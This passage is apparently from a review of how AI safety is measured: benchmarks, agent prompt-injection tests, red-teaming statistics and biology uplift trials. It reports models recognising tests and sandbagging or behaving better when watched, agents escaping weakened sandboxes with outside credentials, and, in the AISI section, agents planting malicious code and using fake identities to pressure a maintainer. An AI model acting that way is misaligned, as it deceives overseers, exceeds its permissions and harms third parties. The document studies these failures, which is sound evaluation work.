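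These differences can't be attributed to the format alone, because a program read off the multiple-choice answers while a language model judged the open-ended ones. A lenient judge probably doesn't explain all of the differences, since the MMLU scores moved the other way. Some of the samples were also small, with only 30 questions from TruthfulQA.

The scaffolding around the model usually had less effect. Gringras's main study, with 60,112 scored answers, compared direct questions with three kinds of scaffold. One let the model reason in steps and use simple tools, and another added a second copy of the model as a critic. Each of these two lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points, within the 2 points that Gringras had decided in advance to treat as negligible. The third, map-reduce, split each question into parts, had the model answer them separately and combined the answers. It lowered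 the score by 7.3 points.

Much of that drop seems to come from damage to the questions. When map-reduce split a multiple-choice question, it usually dropped the answer options, so the model had to work on the parts without them. Gringras put the options back for 200 questions about bias and truthfulness. This recovered between 40 and 91 percent of the loss for four models, but none of it for a fifth, Llama 4. The lower score should still matter to a company that uses map-reduce, but it is poor evidence that the scaffold made the model's values worse.

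The averages also hide large differences between models. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. For Gemini 3 Pro, even the sign of one result depended on how Gringras treated unreadable answers. The tool-using scaffold lowered its score on the multiple-choice tests by 1.6 points if those answers counted as failures, but raised it by 0.6 if they were left out.

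Gringras used Opus 4.6 to build most of the test software and also included it among the models tested, which is an unusual conflict of interest. With Opus's results excluded, the map-reduce effect shrinks to 5.6 points but remains clear. The benchmarks cover everyday failings, so tests for help with biological weapons may or may not be equally sensitive to format.

### What the proportion leaves out

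*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 (79 percent) rely mainly or entirely on the proportion of answers that pass or fail. In such a score, a rude remark can count as much as instructions for a weapon. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. Yu and colleagues warn that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm.

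Readers often can't tell what a proportion covers either. Only 72 benchmarks (34 percent) explicitly state which risks they uncover. The review seems to have counted generously, since its examples of such statements include general warnings about contaminated data. It also found that 170 benchmarks (81 percent) test only for known kinds of risk with predetermined prompts.

A proportion also weights each kind of harm by how many prompts the benchmark's builders wrote about it. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate in each category by how often real users make such requests. On one benchmark they use, Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, failed to refuse 2.2 percent of prompts about self-harm and 4.9 percent of hateful ones. In a collection of real conversations, about 5 queries in 10,000 concerned self-harm and 14 in 10,000 were hateful. Multiplying these gives about one failure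 per 100,000 queries for self-harm and seven for hate. The estimated number of failures in use is therefore about six times as high for hate as for self-harm, although the benchmark failure rate is only about twice as high.

The calculation assumes that real requests are as hard to refuse as the benchmark's prompts. It also ignores severity, though one bad answer about self-harm could easily matter more than several hateful ones.

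### Agent benchmarks that rank models differently

Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four benchmarks for AI agents. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful requests from its user. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email. The fourth, ODCV-Bench, gives agents performance targets.

They used Kendall's W to measure how closely the four rankings agreed. Each benchmark ranks the models from safest to least safe, and a model's total is the sum of its ranks. The more the benchmarks agree, the more spread out these totals are. With m benchmarks and n models, and no ties, W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)), where S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total and the average total. W is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when all the totals are equal.

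Li and colleagues report a W of 0.10, with a P value of 0.94. Four unrelated rankings would agree at least this much 94 percent of the time. Their W would be 0.25 on average, so the benchmarks agreed slightly less than expected by chance.

This is still weak evidence that the benchmarks have nothing in common. One model could not complete AgentHarm, so W covers only 11 models. With so few models and benchmarks, W would have to reach about 0.46 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed moderate agreement. InjecAgent also contributed almost nothing to the ranking because 10 of the 11 models tied at zero successful attacks. Li and colleagues had chosen its harder setting to avoid such ties.

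Much of the disagreement comes from AgentDojo. Of the 11 models, Grok 4.20 did worst on each of the other three benchmarks and best on AgentDojo. Practically every attack in AgentDojo succeeded against GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were among the safest models on AgentHarm. Li and colleagues think that very capable agents follow all the instructions they find, including an attacker's. They support this by showing that models ranked similarly across four of AgentDojo's simulated workplaces, such as a bank and a travel agency. But an error in the set-up or scoring that affected every workplace would also produce similar rankings.

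### Different measurements or different risks

These benchmarks could all be sound even if a correctly calculated W were near zero. An agent that refuses to commit fraud for its user may still obey an instruction hidden in an email, because these are different weaknesses and need different defences. If the benchmarks measure different risks, each ranking can be right, and averaging them would hide information a developer needs. Gringras estimated the reliability of an average over four benchmarks at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with an interval from 0 to 0.88. That interval is too wide to justify basing a release decision on the average.

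Researchers can isolate the effect of measurement by scoring the same answers in different ways. The rescoring of HELM did this, and *Safe for Whom?* did it by giving the judge information about the user. The resulting differences in scores can't reflect a change in the models' behaviour. Gringras's format experiment isolates this effect less well, because the models wrote new answers for each format.

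Researchers can look for differences in risk by keeping the scoring the same and varying the danger being tested. With HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, testers can do this by combining the requests with different attack methods. *False Floors* (2026) compared 19 models on 16 such methods and found that the model with the best overall score ranked first against only 2 of them. On SORRY-Bench, another benchmark, the overall winner ranked first in three of four areas. Resistance to one attack method evidently doesn't guarantee resistance to another, although the top rank can also change by chance when the best models have similar scores.

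The disagreement between InjecAgent and AgentDojo is harder to explain by a difference in risk, because both test prompt injection. Li and colleagues classify benchmarks by six methodological features, and these two differ only in how realistic the agent's environment is and whether the benchmark also reports how useful the agent was. Yet GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted all 50 attacks on InjecAgent and almost none of the 250 on AgentDojo. The cause must be the particular attacks or how the researchers ran and scored them.

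### Reading a clean score

The InjecAgent result alone would give an upper bound of about 6 percent on the success rate of such attacks. But if the AgentDojo scores are right, the same models fail nearly 100 percent of the time on other attacks of the same general kind. A clean benchmark score is good evidence of a low harm rate under the test conditions, if the judge is accurate and there are enough prompts. It isn't evidence about the whole category of harm in the benchmark's name.

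A model can also get a clean score for reasons that have little to do with safety. An agent may fail to carry out an attacker's instructions because it isn't competent enough. One benchmark's developers called this "security by incompetence", and it disappears as models improve. Another agent may avoid harm by refusing almost everything. Of the 40 agent benchmarks that Li and colleagues reviewed, 24 measure only safety, so their scores can't distinguish such an agent from one that is both safe and useful.

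A clean score on one attack benchmark does not necessarily carry over to another. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with ordinary user queries, measuring the distance between whole collections, and found the two benchmarks about as far from each other as from the ordinary queries. How closely either benchmark resembles real attack traffic is unknown.

A benchmark may also come to resemble real use less over time. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) reports interviews with people who develop safety benchmarks. The developers acknowledged that the requests models receive and people's ideas of what is safe both change over time, which can make a benchmark less valid. Only one reported regularly updating his benchmark in response. An old benchmark is still useful for checking whether a new version of a model has got worse, if testers keep the prompts, settings and judge the same. But as requests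 change, a clean score on it becomes weaker evidence about current use.

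## Expert attempts to bring out harmful behaviour

Red-teamers read each of a model's answers and adapt their approach, as a real attacker would, so they can find weaknesses that a fixed benchmark would miss. In dangerous-capability testing, experts give the model a difficult task, such as breaking into a computer network, and any tools that might help. They often switch off the model's safeguards to find out the most it can do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, does this in its hacking tests, according to its *Incident Report* of August 2026.

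### What success and failure prove

A success shows, though not quite conclusively, that a model can do something dangerous. OpenAI warns in its guidance on outside evaluations that a model may exploit a shortcut in the scoring, or may have seen the answers in its training data or found them online during the test. Kaur expresses this doubt as a false-positive probability. If a procedure would report a capability 1 percent of the time when a model lacks it, a reproduced success can multiply the odds that the model has it by as much as 100. A failure shows only that these testers did not manage to bring the capability out, and it barely changes those odds if testers would rarely do so even when the model has it.

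Failure to bring out harmful behaviour is stronger evidence of safety when the testers are better at it than any likely attacker. Barnett and Thiergart think testers could in principle use this argument to rule out misuse by people, because they would only need to find what an attacker could find. Testers can get an advantage by using a version of the model without safety training, or by retraining it for the dangerous task. They lose most of that advantage if someone steals the model's weights (the numbers that define it) or the developer publishes them. Barnett and Thiergart expect testers to outdo amateurs but perhaps not a hostile state. The argument also doesn't cover a model that acts on its own, because the model might use abilities that no human managed to bring out.

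### Telling dangerous models from safe ones

The value of a failed attack as evidence depends on two rates, which Kaur calls q₁ and q₀. The first is the probability that the procedure brings out harm from a model that has the dangerous property, and the second is the probability that it does so from a model that lacks it. The likelihood ratio of a failure is (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). The further apart the two rates are, the better the procedure distinguishes dangerous models from safe ones.

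If a team's attacks succeed against 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of safe ones, a failure is one ninth as likely with a dangerous model as with a safe one (0.1/0.9). If another team's attacks also succeed against 90 percent of dangerous models, but against 85 percent of safe ones, a failure is two thirds as likely with a dangerous model as with a safe one (0.1/0.15). The table shows what someone who began with even odds that a model is dangerous should believe after one attempt.

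| q₁ | q₀ | Chance the model is dangerous after a success | Chance after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 51% | 40% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% | 50% |

Five independent failures by the second team would still be slightly weaker evidence than one failure by the first. These rates are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements of real teams.

Researchers often report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that work. Both teams have a rate of 90 percent against dangerous models, so we can't use that figure to tell which team's failures are evidence that a model is safe. A team can easily end up with a high q₀. For example, if its graders count any text about explosives as harmful, it will report success against models that offer nothing beyond what is in a school chemistry book.

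A procedure that discriminates well can be very efficient. Kaur calculates that one failure by the first team to elicit harm provides about as much evidence as 4,400 clean benchmark prompts when the worrying harm rate is one in 1,000 and the acceptable rate is one in 2,000.

### Positive controls

Testers can't measure q₁ on the model they are investigating, because they don't yet know whether that model is dangerous. They have to estimate q₁ from repeated runs on a positive control, such as a model that the developer has trained to have the harmful property.

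A few runs give only a rough estimate of q₁. If testers find the problem in 9 of 10 independent attempts, the 95 percent interval for q₁ runs from about 56 to 99.7 percent. With a q₀ of 0.1, a later failure to find the problem in the real model would divide the odds of danger by nine if q₁ were 90 percent, but only by about two if it were 56 percent.

Measuring q₀ is even harder, because testers need a model they already know to be acceptable. If they have none, Kaur suggests using an upper bound on q₀, which is cautious because it treats a clean result as weaker evidence. The control may also be unrepresentative, because a property that a developer planted on purpose could be easier to find than one that appeared by accident in training. The measured q₁ would then be too high for accidental properties.

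### Why a long campaign is one trial

A campaign of connected messages counts as one trial because the messages can all fail for the same reason. For example, an expert who starts with a wrong idea about the model's weak point may send 100 messages based on that idea.

A campaign of 100 messages that elicits no harmful behaviour counts as one clean trial, which gives an upper bound of 95 percent on how often such campaigns succeed. That is almost no limit. Treating the messages as 100 independent trials and applying the rule of three would wrongly give an upper bound of 3 percent. To get a second trial, the testers have to start again with a different expert or random seed and carry nothing over from the first attempt. Longer campaigns can still be worthwhile because they may raise q₁.

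### Weak elicitation

A clean result can mislead because the testers did not bring out an ability that the model has, as in the early test of GPT-4 Turbo with weaker scaffolding. OpenAI's guidance mentions two less visible causes. A model may refuse a task it could do, or a task may be impossible because a file is missing or a tool is unreliable. If a task is impossible, q₁ is zero and failing it is no evidence of safety. A positive control would show that the task is impossible, provided the testers ran it on the same task with the same tools.

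Controls can't show whether someone will later find a better method. Barnett and Thiergart say there is no principled way to tell whether testers have drawn out a model's best performance. They add that a model that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task might still learn the missing skills from material in a user's prompt.

Evaluators can search harder by using AI systems to do the searching. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, describes auditor agents that get large amounts of computing power, alter tasks and adapt to what the tested model does. They have caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating records to replace lost data without telling the user. OpenAI wants to make such audits a core part of its safety argument. However, the paper doesn't give the auditors' detection rate on a positive control, so it is hard to know what it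 would mean if an audit found nothing.

### Models that recognise the test

Even a skilled search can be misleading if the model has evaluation awareness, meaning it recognises that it is being tested. It might then behave better than usual or "sandbag" (deliberately perform below its ability). Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, citing Anthropic's 2026 risk report, says that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. If the model under test recognises the procedure and the positive control does not, the measured q₁ will be too high.

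Anthropic investigated the effect of test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, the model said it was being tested or refused to answer about 13 percent of the time, much more often than earlier models. Researchers then suppressed patterns of internal activity they had linked to fake or suspicious content. The model mentioned being tested much less and in some cases misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so awareness accounted for only part of the improvement. But Anthropic could not rule out that awareness partly explained the low deception rates in its tests.

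Models' awareness of being tested has since become common. In June 2026 Anthropic called the rates of this awareness in Mythos 5 "significant, and not always verbalized", so testers who read only the model's written reasoning would miss some cases. The same month, Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. The finding came from a lab called Neo Research, and the models included Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*).

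Anthropic's Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, has the highest measured rate of evaluation awareness among the company's recent models. Anthropic had an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states examine transcripts of its behavioural audit. A judge then scored how far the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43 percent of transcripts reached the threshold, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell how much to discount the clean results.

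The gap matters because Mythos 5.2 also did very well on a safety test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by breaking out of a deliberately weakened sandbox (an enclosed test environment). Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of the scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent. Some of that fall could be because Mythos 5.2 recognised the test. But Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 had almost the same awareness scores, and their rates were 3.3 and 21 percent, so awareness as Anthropic measures it is probably not the main explanation for every improvement.

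An outside experiment suggests that the effect can be large. Fable 5.2 is the widely available version of Mythos 5.2, with stricter safeguards around the same underlying model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat. It cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began by stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 percent. peralice did the work in a couple of days on one environment and calls it very tentative.

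Models can look less safe in tests than they are in real use, as OpenAI found in a study of six of its models. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the researchers compared a test of whether models respect warnings with similar situations from real programming work. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. They also mentioned being evaluated in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test cases, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 percent of cases in real use.

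The models' guesses about the test's purpose may explain this. Models succeeded 61.3 percent of the time when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8 percent of the time when they inferred that it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they mistook the warning for a malicious instruction. The test cases matched the real cases only approximately, and the study included only six models. But it casts doubt on any standard correction for awareness, because even the direction of the error can change. OpenAI still found the test useful for comparing models, since those that did better on it also tended to do better in real use.

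Evaluators have mostly responded by relying less on behavioural tests alone. Anthropic acknowledged that awareness makes its 5.2 models' behaviour harder to predict, but still rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low. It also drew on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, external testing and research into the models' internal workings. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, is taking a similar approach at OpenAI. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will assess whether strong tests and red-teaming fail to bring out attempts to subvert oversight. It will separately assess whether training rewarded such attempts, whether any occurred during internal use, and whether the reasoning behind them would be detectable.

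### AISI's 122 runs

AISI's report describes harmful behaviour that a smaller test could easily have missed. In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models to compare a new simulated network with an existing one. In 10 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

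Ten runs in 122 is 8.2 percent. At that rate, if AISI had done only ten runs, the chance of seeing nothing wrong would have been (1 − 0.082)¹⁰, or about 43 percent. AISI would have needed about 35 runs to reduce that chance to 5 percent.

The pooled rate is rough because the models differed widely. Mythos 5 had incidents in 9 of its 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol had one in 35, and the other five models had none in 44. At those rates, a set of ten runs would have no incidents about 10 percent of the time for Mythos 5 and 75 percent of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models averaged only about nine runs each. Nine runs without an incident give an upper bound of 28 percent, which is higher than the 21 percent observed for Mythos 5, so the results can't show that any one of those five was safer than Mythos 5.

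The runs were not fully independent either. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts and materials, and later agents found and used them. Some of the ten incidents may therefore have the same origin. Such dependence generally makes a clean set of ten runs more likely than the simple formula gives.

A larger sample would not have been enough if nobody had looked for this behaviour. The challenge tested hacking skill, and the score would not have revealed the problem. AISI also had no monitoring designed to watch the runs as they happened. Staff reviewed all the runs only after AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers.

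In June, a month before these runs, Anthropic described Mythos 5's level of misaligned behaviour as low in its own automated assessment. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because AISI's conditions were unusual. AISI allowed open internet access, switched off the developers' filters, and didn't tell the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that it could only solve the challenge by going beyond the intended task, but agents also broke the limits in some runs without that fault. AISI doesn't know how likely the behaviour is in other settings. It also can't yet say when the agents recognised that their actions were real, or to what extent they believed they were in a fictional test.

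## Controlled trials of whether AI helps people do harm

In an uplift trial, researchers give people a task, let some of them use AI, and measure how much better those people do than the rest. Benchmarks and red-teaming test what a model will say or do, but they don't show how much it would help someone.

### How an uplift trial works

The researchers assign participants to two groups at random. If participants could choose, those who picked AI might be more motivated or skilled, and the researchers would wrongly attribute their success to the model. Random assignment balances such differences on average, and statistical methods can account for the imbalances that remain by chance.

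The control group can use the internet but not AI. This is the right comparison because someone planning harm already has a search engine. Researchers choose the main outcome in advance, and usually register it, so that they can't later pick whichever measure looks best. Participants do a harmless task as a proxy for dangerous work that needs similar skills.

Suppose a fraction a of the AI group succeeds and a fraction c of the control group does. Researchers can report the uplift as a difference, a − c, or as a risk ratio, a/c ("risk" means the probability of the outcome, even if the outcome is success). Some researchers use the odds ratio, which is a/(1 − a) divided by c/(1 − c). The choice matters a lot when success is rare, because a rise from 1 to 3 percent triples the success rate but adds only two percentage points.

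All of these figures measure the people and the model together. A null result can mean that the model lacks the necessary information, or that the participants couldn't get that information out of it. The combined measure is the relevant one for predicting harm soon after release. But people get better at using AI, so the same model may give more uplift a year later.

Researchers also use this design to study other questions, including political persuasion, but the biology trials show its strengths and weaknesses well. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, summarises two early studies, from 2024, that tested whether people could plan better with AI. OpenAI tested 100 participants and found at most a mild, non-significant gain in accuracy from using GPT-4 compared with the internet alone. RAND, a research institute, found no statistically significant difference in viability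 between attack plans made with and without a language model. Both null results are for models that are now very old, and neither study involved laboratory work.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a trial in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks to work alone on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence, but with harmless materials. The 76 people in the control group could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

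The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2 percent) did so, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 percent) in the control group. The risk ratio was 0.79 (95 percent interval 0.24 to 2.62), and the difference was −1.4 percentage points (interval −9.9 to 6.9).

Both intervals are correct, but they give very different impressions. Going by the ratio, AI could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it, so we have learned almost nothing. Going by the difference, AI raised the success rate by at most about seven points, much less than experts had predicted. The ratio is so uncertain because it compares two very small numbers. It would have been about 2 if two more people in the AI group and two fewer in the control group had succeeded.

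### Why the trial had too little power

Hong and colleagues expected 18.8 percent of the control group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to succeed. They needed about 75 people in each group for a 90 percent chance of detecting that difference, and they recruited that many. In a separate survey, subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) forecast 12 percent for the control group and 27 percent for the AI group. The control group's actual success rate was about half the survey forecast and about a third of the rate the researchers had expected.

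At a control rate of 6.6 percent, an odds ratio of 2 would mean that 12.3 percent of the AI group succeeded. That is nine or ten people out of 77, compared with five if AI made no difference, and chance can easily hide a gap that small. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had 73 percent power to detect an odds ratio of 3 but only about 36 percent power to detect an odds ratio of 2, so it would have missed a real doubling of the odds nearly two times in three. By a standard approximation, 80 percent power to detect an odds ratio of 2 would have required more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as took part.

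The trial still had enough power for the effect it was designed to find. The 21.6-point gain assumed in planning and the 15-point gain forecast are both well outside the interval. The trial could not detect a smaller effect, and the planners would have needed a better estimate of how often novices succeed without AI to know this in advance. Hong and colleagues therefore recommend larger pilot studies, or longer trials that give people more time to finish.

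### Signs of a smaller effect

The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3 percent of the control group (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7 and 62.5 percent (P = 0.025). This second result is weaker than its P value suggests, because Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks and because excluding people who stopped attending partly undoes the random assignment.

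They also divided four of the tasks into steps and recorded how far each person got. At 21 of the 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the control group had completed the step. These results are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. A statistical model of each person's progress gave a probability of between 81 and 96 percent, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

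After seeing how few people had succeeded, Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks together. They estimated a risk ratio of 1.42 for a typical task of this kind, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit is the same as for the main outcome by coincidence.) The probability that the ratio is above 1 is about 85 percent.

For the three core tasks together, the same model gives a ratio of 1.32, although the raw figure is 0.79. The estimate is higher because the model also uses data from tasks where the AI group did better. This is reasonable if AI helps about equally with every task, but misleading if it mostly helps with the easier ones. Other versions of the model gave similar pooled estimates, which is reassuring, but they all use data from the same 153 people. The figure of 1.42 is a sensible best guess that a later trial should test.

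### What the results support

| Statement | Do the data support it? |
|---|---|
| The trial did not detect a difference in how many people completed the core tasks | Yes |
| In this setting, AI raised the completion rate by less than about 7 percentage points | Yes, with 95 percent confidence |
| AI probably helped novices get further through the tasks | Tentatively, from exploratory analyses |
| AI did not double the completion rate | No, because the interval for the ratio reaches 2.62 |
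| AI does not help novices in the laboratory | No |
| Newer models would give the same result | No, because the trial used models from mid-2025 |

The abstract states that the models "did not substantially increase novice completion of complex laboratory procedures". This is right if "substantially" means by ten percentage points, but the trial can't rule out a doubling of the completion rate, which many people would also call substantial. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper about testing whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, summarises the result more carefully, reporting "no statistically significant overall uplift" and adding that high failure rates in both groups affected the statistical power.

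The trial also made some things harder than they would be in a real attack, and others easier. Participants worked for four hours a day, could not study the tasks at home and could not ask anyone for help. A determined attacker would have none of these limits. But the researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and let participants do the tasks separately, whereas an attacker would have to find the equipment and materials and join all the steps together.

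### Clumsy hands or bad advice

By 2025 AI models were beating experts on biology benchmarks, so it is surprising that they helped novices so little. Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks overstate how much a model can help a novice. Experts write the questions in technical language, while a novice may not know the right question or recognise a wrong answer. Laboratory work also takes tacit knowledge, which people pick up by watching and practising. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Many people in the AI group also didn't use everything the models could do, and 40 percent never uploaded a photograph.

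Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another cause by examining the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts. The task they studied began with choices people could make entirely on a computer. According to the original analysis, 60 people in the AI group requested materials, 56 of them correctly, but only 12 completed the task. That made it look as if nearly everyone knew what to do but most failed in the lab work.

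Many of the 56 had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used the wrong materials and four more used the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded, so the success rate at the bench was as high as 41 percent (12 of 29) rather than 21 percent (12 of 56). This was also the only one of the five tasks where the AI group did worse than the control group (12 of 77 succeeded, compared with 14 of 76).

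Newer, better models could help a lot if the main obstacle is bad advice, but they won't help much if it is people's poor manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and respond better to badly written prompts.

By a rough calculation, if all 60 people had made the right choices and then succeeded as often as the 29 did, about 25 would have completed the task. That is 32 percent of the AI group, compared with 18 percent of the control group. This estimate is probably too high, because people who chose well may also have been better at lab work. 17 of the 29 failed even with the right choices, so bad advice can't have been the only obstacle.

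### Large gains at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts working without AI had scores on four of the sets, and the novices with AI beat them on three of those.

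The models on their own often did better than novices using them, so the participants were not getting everything they could from the models. More skilled users might have gained more. Safeguards didn't seem to hold participants back much, since 89.6 percent reported little difficulty getting the information they needed.

The design was looser than in the laboratory trial. Ten people without a science background alternated between working with and without AI. Comparing each person with themselves removes differences in ability, but ten people is a small sample. The other 47 could program and had a science background, and each worked in one condition, usually on one task. Some participants already had experience with prompting and evaluating models, and a few found questions from two of the public benchmarks posted online. These weaknesses make the exact figure doubtful, but they seem unlikely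 to account for most of a fourfold difference.

### A pilot with ten people

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried a three-day biology task. Five had the internet and ChatGPT with its o1 model, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three of the five with ChatGPT completed all three days, compared with one of the five without it. A later chemical check confirmed the intended product for only two of those three.

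If AI made no difference, a result of three to one or larger in its favour would occur about 26 percent of the time. With five people in each group, the gap would have to be at least four people to be statistically significant, even in a one-sided test. The staff also helped anyone who got stuck, so the results don't show what either group could have done without that help. Romero-Severson and colleagues describe their results as consistent with uplift and say that the study was too small for statistical significance.

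### Why an average would mislead

Studies are usually combined by weighting each result by its precision. Doing this for these three, with all results treated as risk ratios, gives an average of about 3.3, with an interval from 2.1 to 5.1. The average is high because the computer-based study has the narrowest interval and so gets about 80 percent of the weight. It is a poor estimate of how much AI changes a novice's chance of success in a laboratory, because the only large laboratory trial gave a ratio of 0.79, and even its upper limit of 2.62 is below 3.3.

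The interval around the average is also misleadingly narrow, because it reflects the uncertainty within each study but not the differences between studies. One study counted correct answers, another counted people who completed a long series of physical tasks, and in the pilot, people completed a shorter task with help. The participants and models also differed. The gap between the two larger studies is wider than chance would easily explain (P is about 0.01), so their results are heterogeneous.

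*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* concludes that AI may help novices much more with computer work than with bench work. That can't fully explain the disagreement, because notebooks from the laboratory trial show that people also made mistakes at a computer-based step. The difference may depend partly on how well the 2025 models handled a particular problem. A trial that gave the same people both kinds of work with the same models would help to settle this.

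Success at one stage of a project is weak evidence that the whole project will succeed. Someone who answers four times as many questions correctly has overcome one obstacle and may still fail at the next. But if AI removes the obstacles in the computer work, only the physical ones remain, and people can practise the physical work.

### High scores and small trials

Newer models also beat experts on biology benchmarks. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Beam scored 52 percent on a virology test, compared with 21.1 percent for human experts, and 61 percent on a test about dangerous human pathogens, compared with an expert reference of 31 percent. Reflection AI notes that such tests do not directly assess how much a model improves a user's laboratory performance.

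A developer could try to measure this with a quick trial of its own. Suppose ten novices use the new model, ten use an older one that anybody can already download, and nearly all of them score zero. This wouldn't show that neither model gives uplift, because the trial has no internet-only group for comparison. The groups are also far too small to compare the two models. If one of the ten people in a group scores above zero, the true rate could be as high as 45 percent.

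Better benchmarks might narrow the gap between test scores and laboratory results. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks that require a model to interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI points out that benchmarks built from figures in scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work. The new tasks should be more realistic, but they still test a model without a novice using it.

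### Should uplift studies test for significance?

Romero-Severson and colleagues think formal significance tests are poorly suited to this kind of study, because people vary too much in aptitude and motivation and success is too hard to measure. They would rather record in detail how people use AI and where they go wrong. For example, when their volunteers tried an earlier version of ChatGPT with voice and video, its instructions often included pressing a red button that the equipment didn't have, a problem that a pass rate would not have revealed. They add that regulators don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer from these studies.

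They are right about the value of detailed records. Notebooks and transcripts showed that about half of the people in the AI group who requested materials had used the wrong ones or a wrong method, which no significance test on the final results could have revealed. But differences between people are a reason to use random assignment and larger groups, because otherwise nobody can tell whether AI or luck caused the result. A developer also has to make a yes-or-no decision about releasing a model, whatever regulators need. Altman and Bland's advice to look for the size of the effect, with its confidence interval, seems more useful here than a significance test or a description alone.

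Romero-Severson and colleagues also suggest dividing a task into segments and letting participants attempt every segment, even if they failed the previous one. This would make trials more informative. In the eight-week trial, people who failed an early task could be kept from attempting a later one, which left little data on the later tasks.

They also recommend a task that almost nobody in the control group can complete, so that any uplift stands out. That works if the uplift is large. In a trial with 153 people, six successes in the AI group and none in the control group would be statistically significant. But in the eight-week trial, few people in the control group could complete the tasks, and the AI group could hardly complete them either. When both groups mostly fail, a moderate effect can show up only in partial progress.

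### Time, money and the choice of threat

A trial like this takes much longer than a developer usually has between finishing a model and releasing it. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out while the participants were still at work, and the results appeared about six months after the trial ended. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Building a large biology benchmark costs about as much, but developers can rerun a benchmark on every new model, while a new trial needs new participants and another eight weeks.

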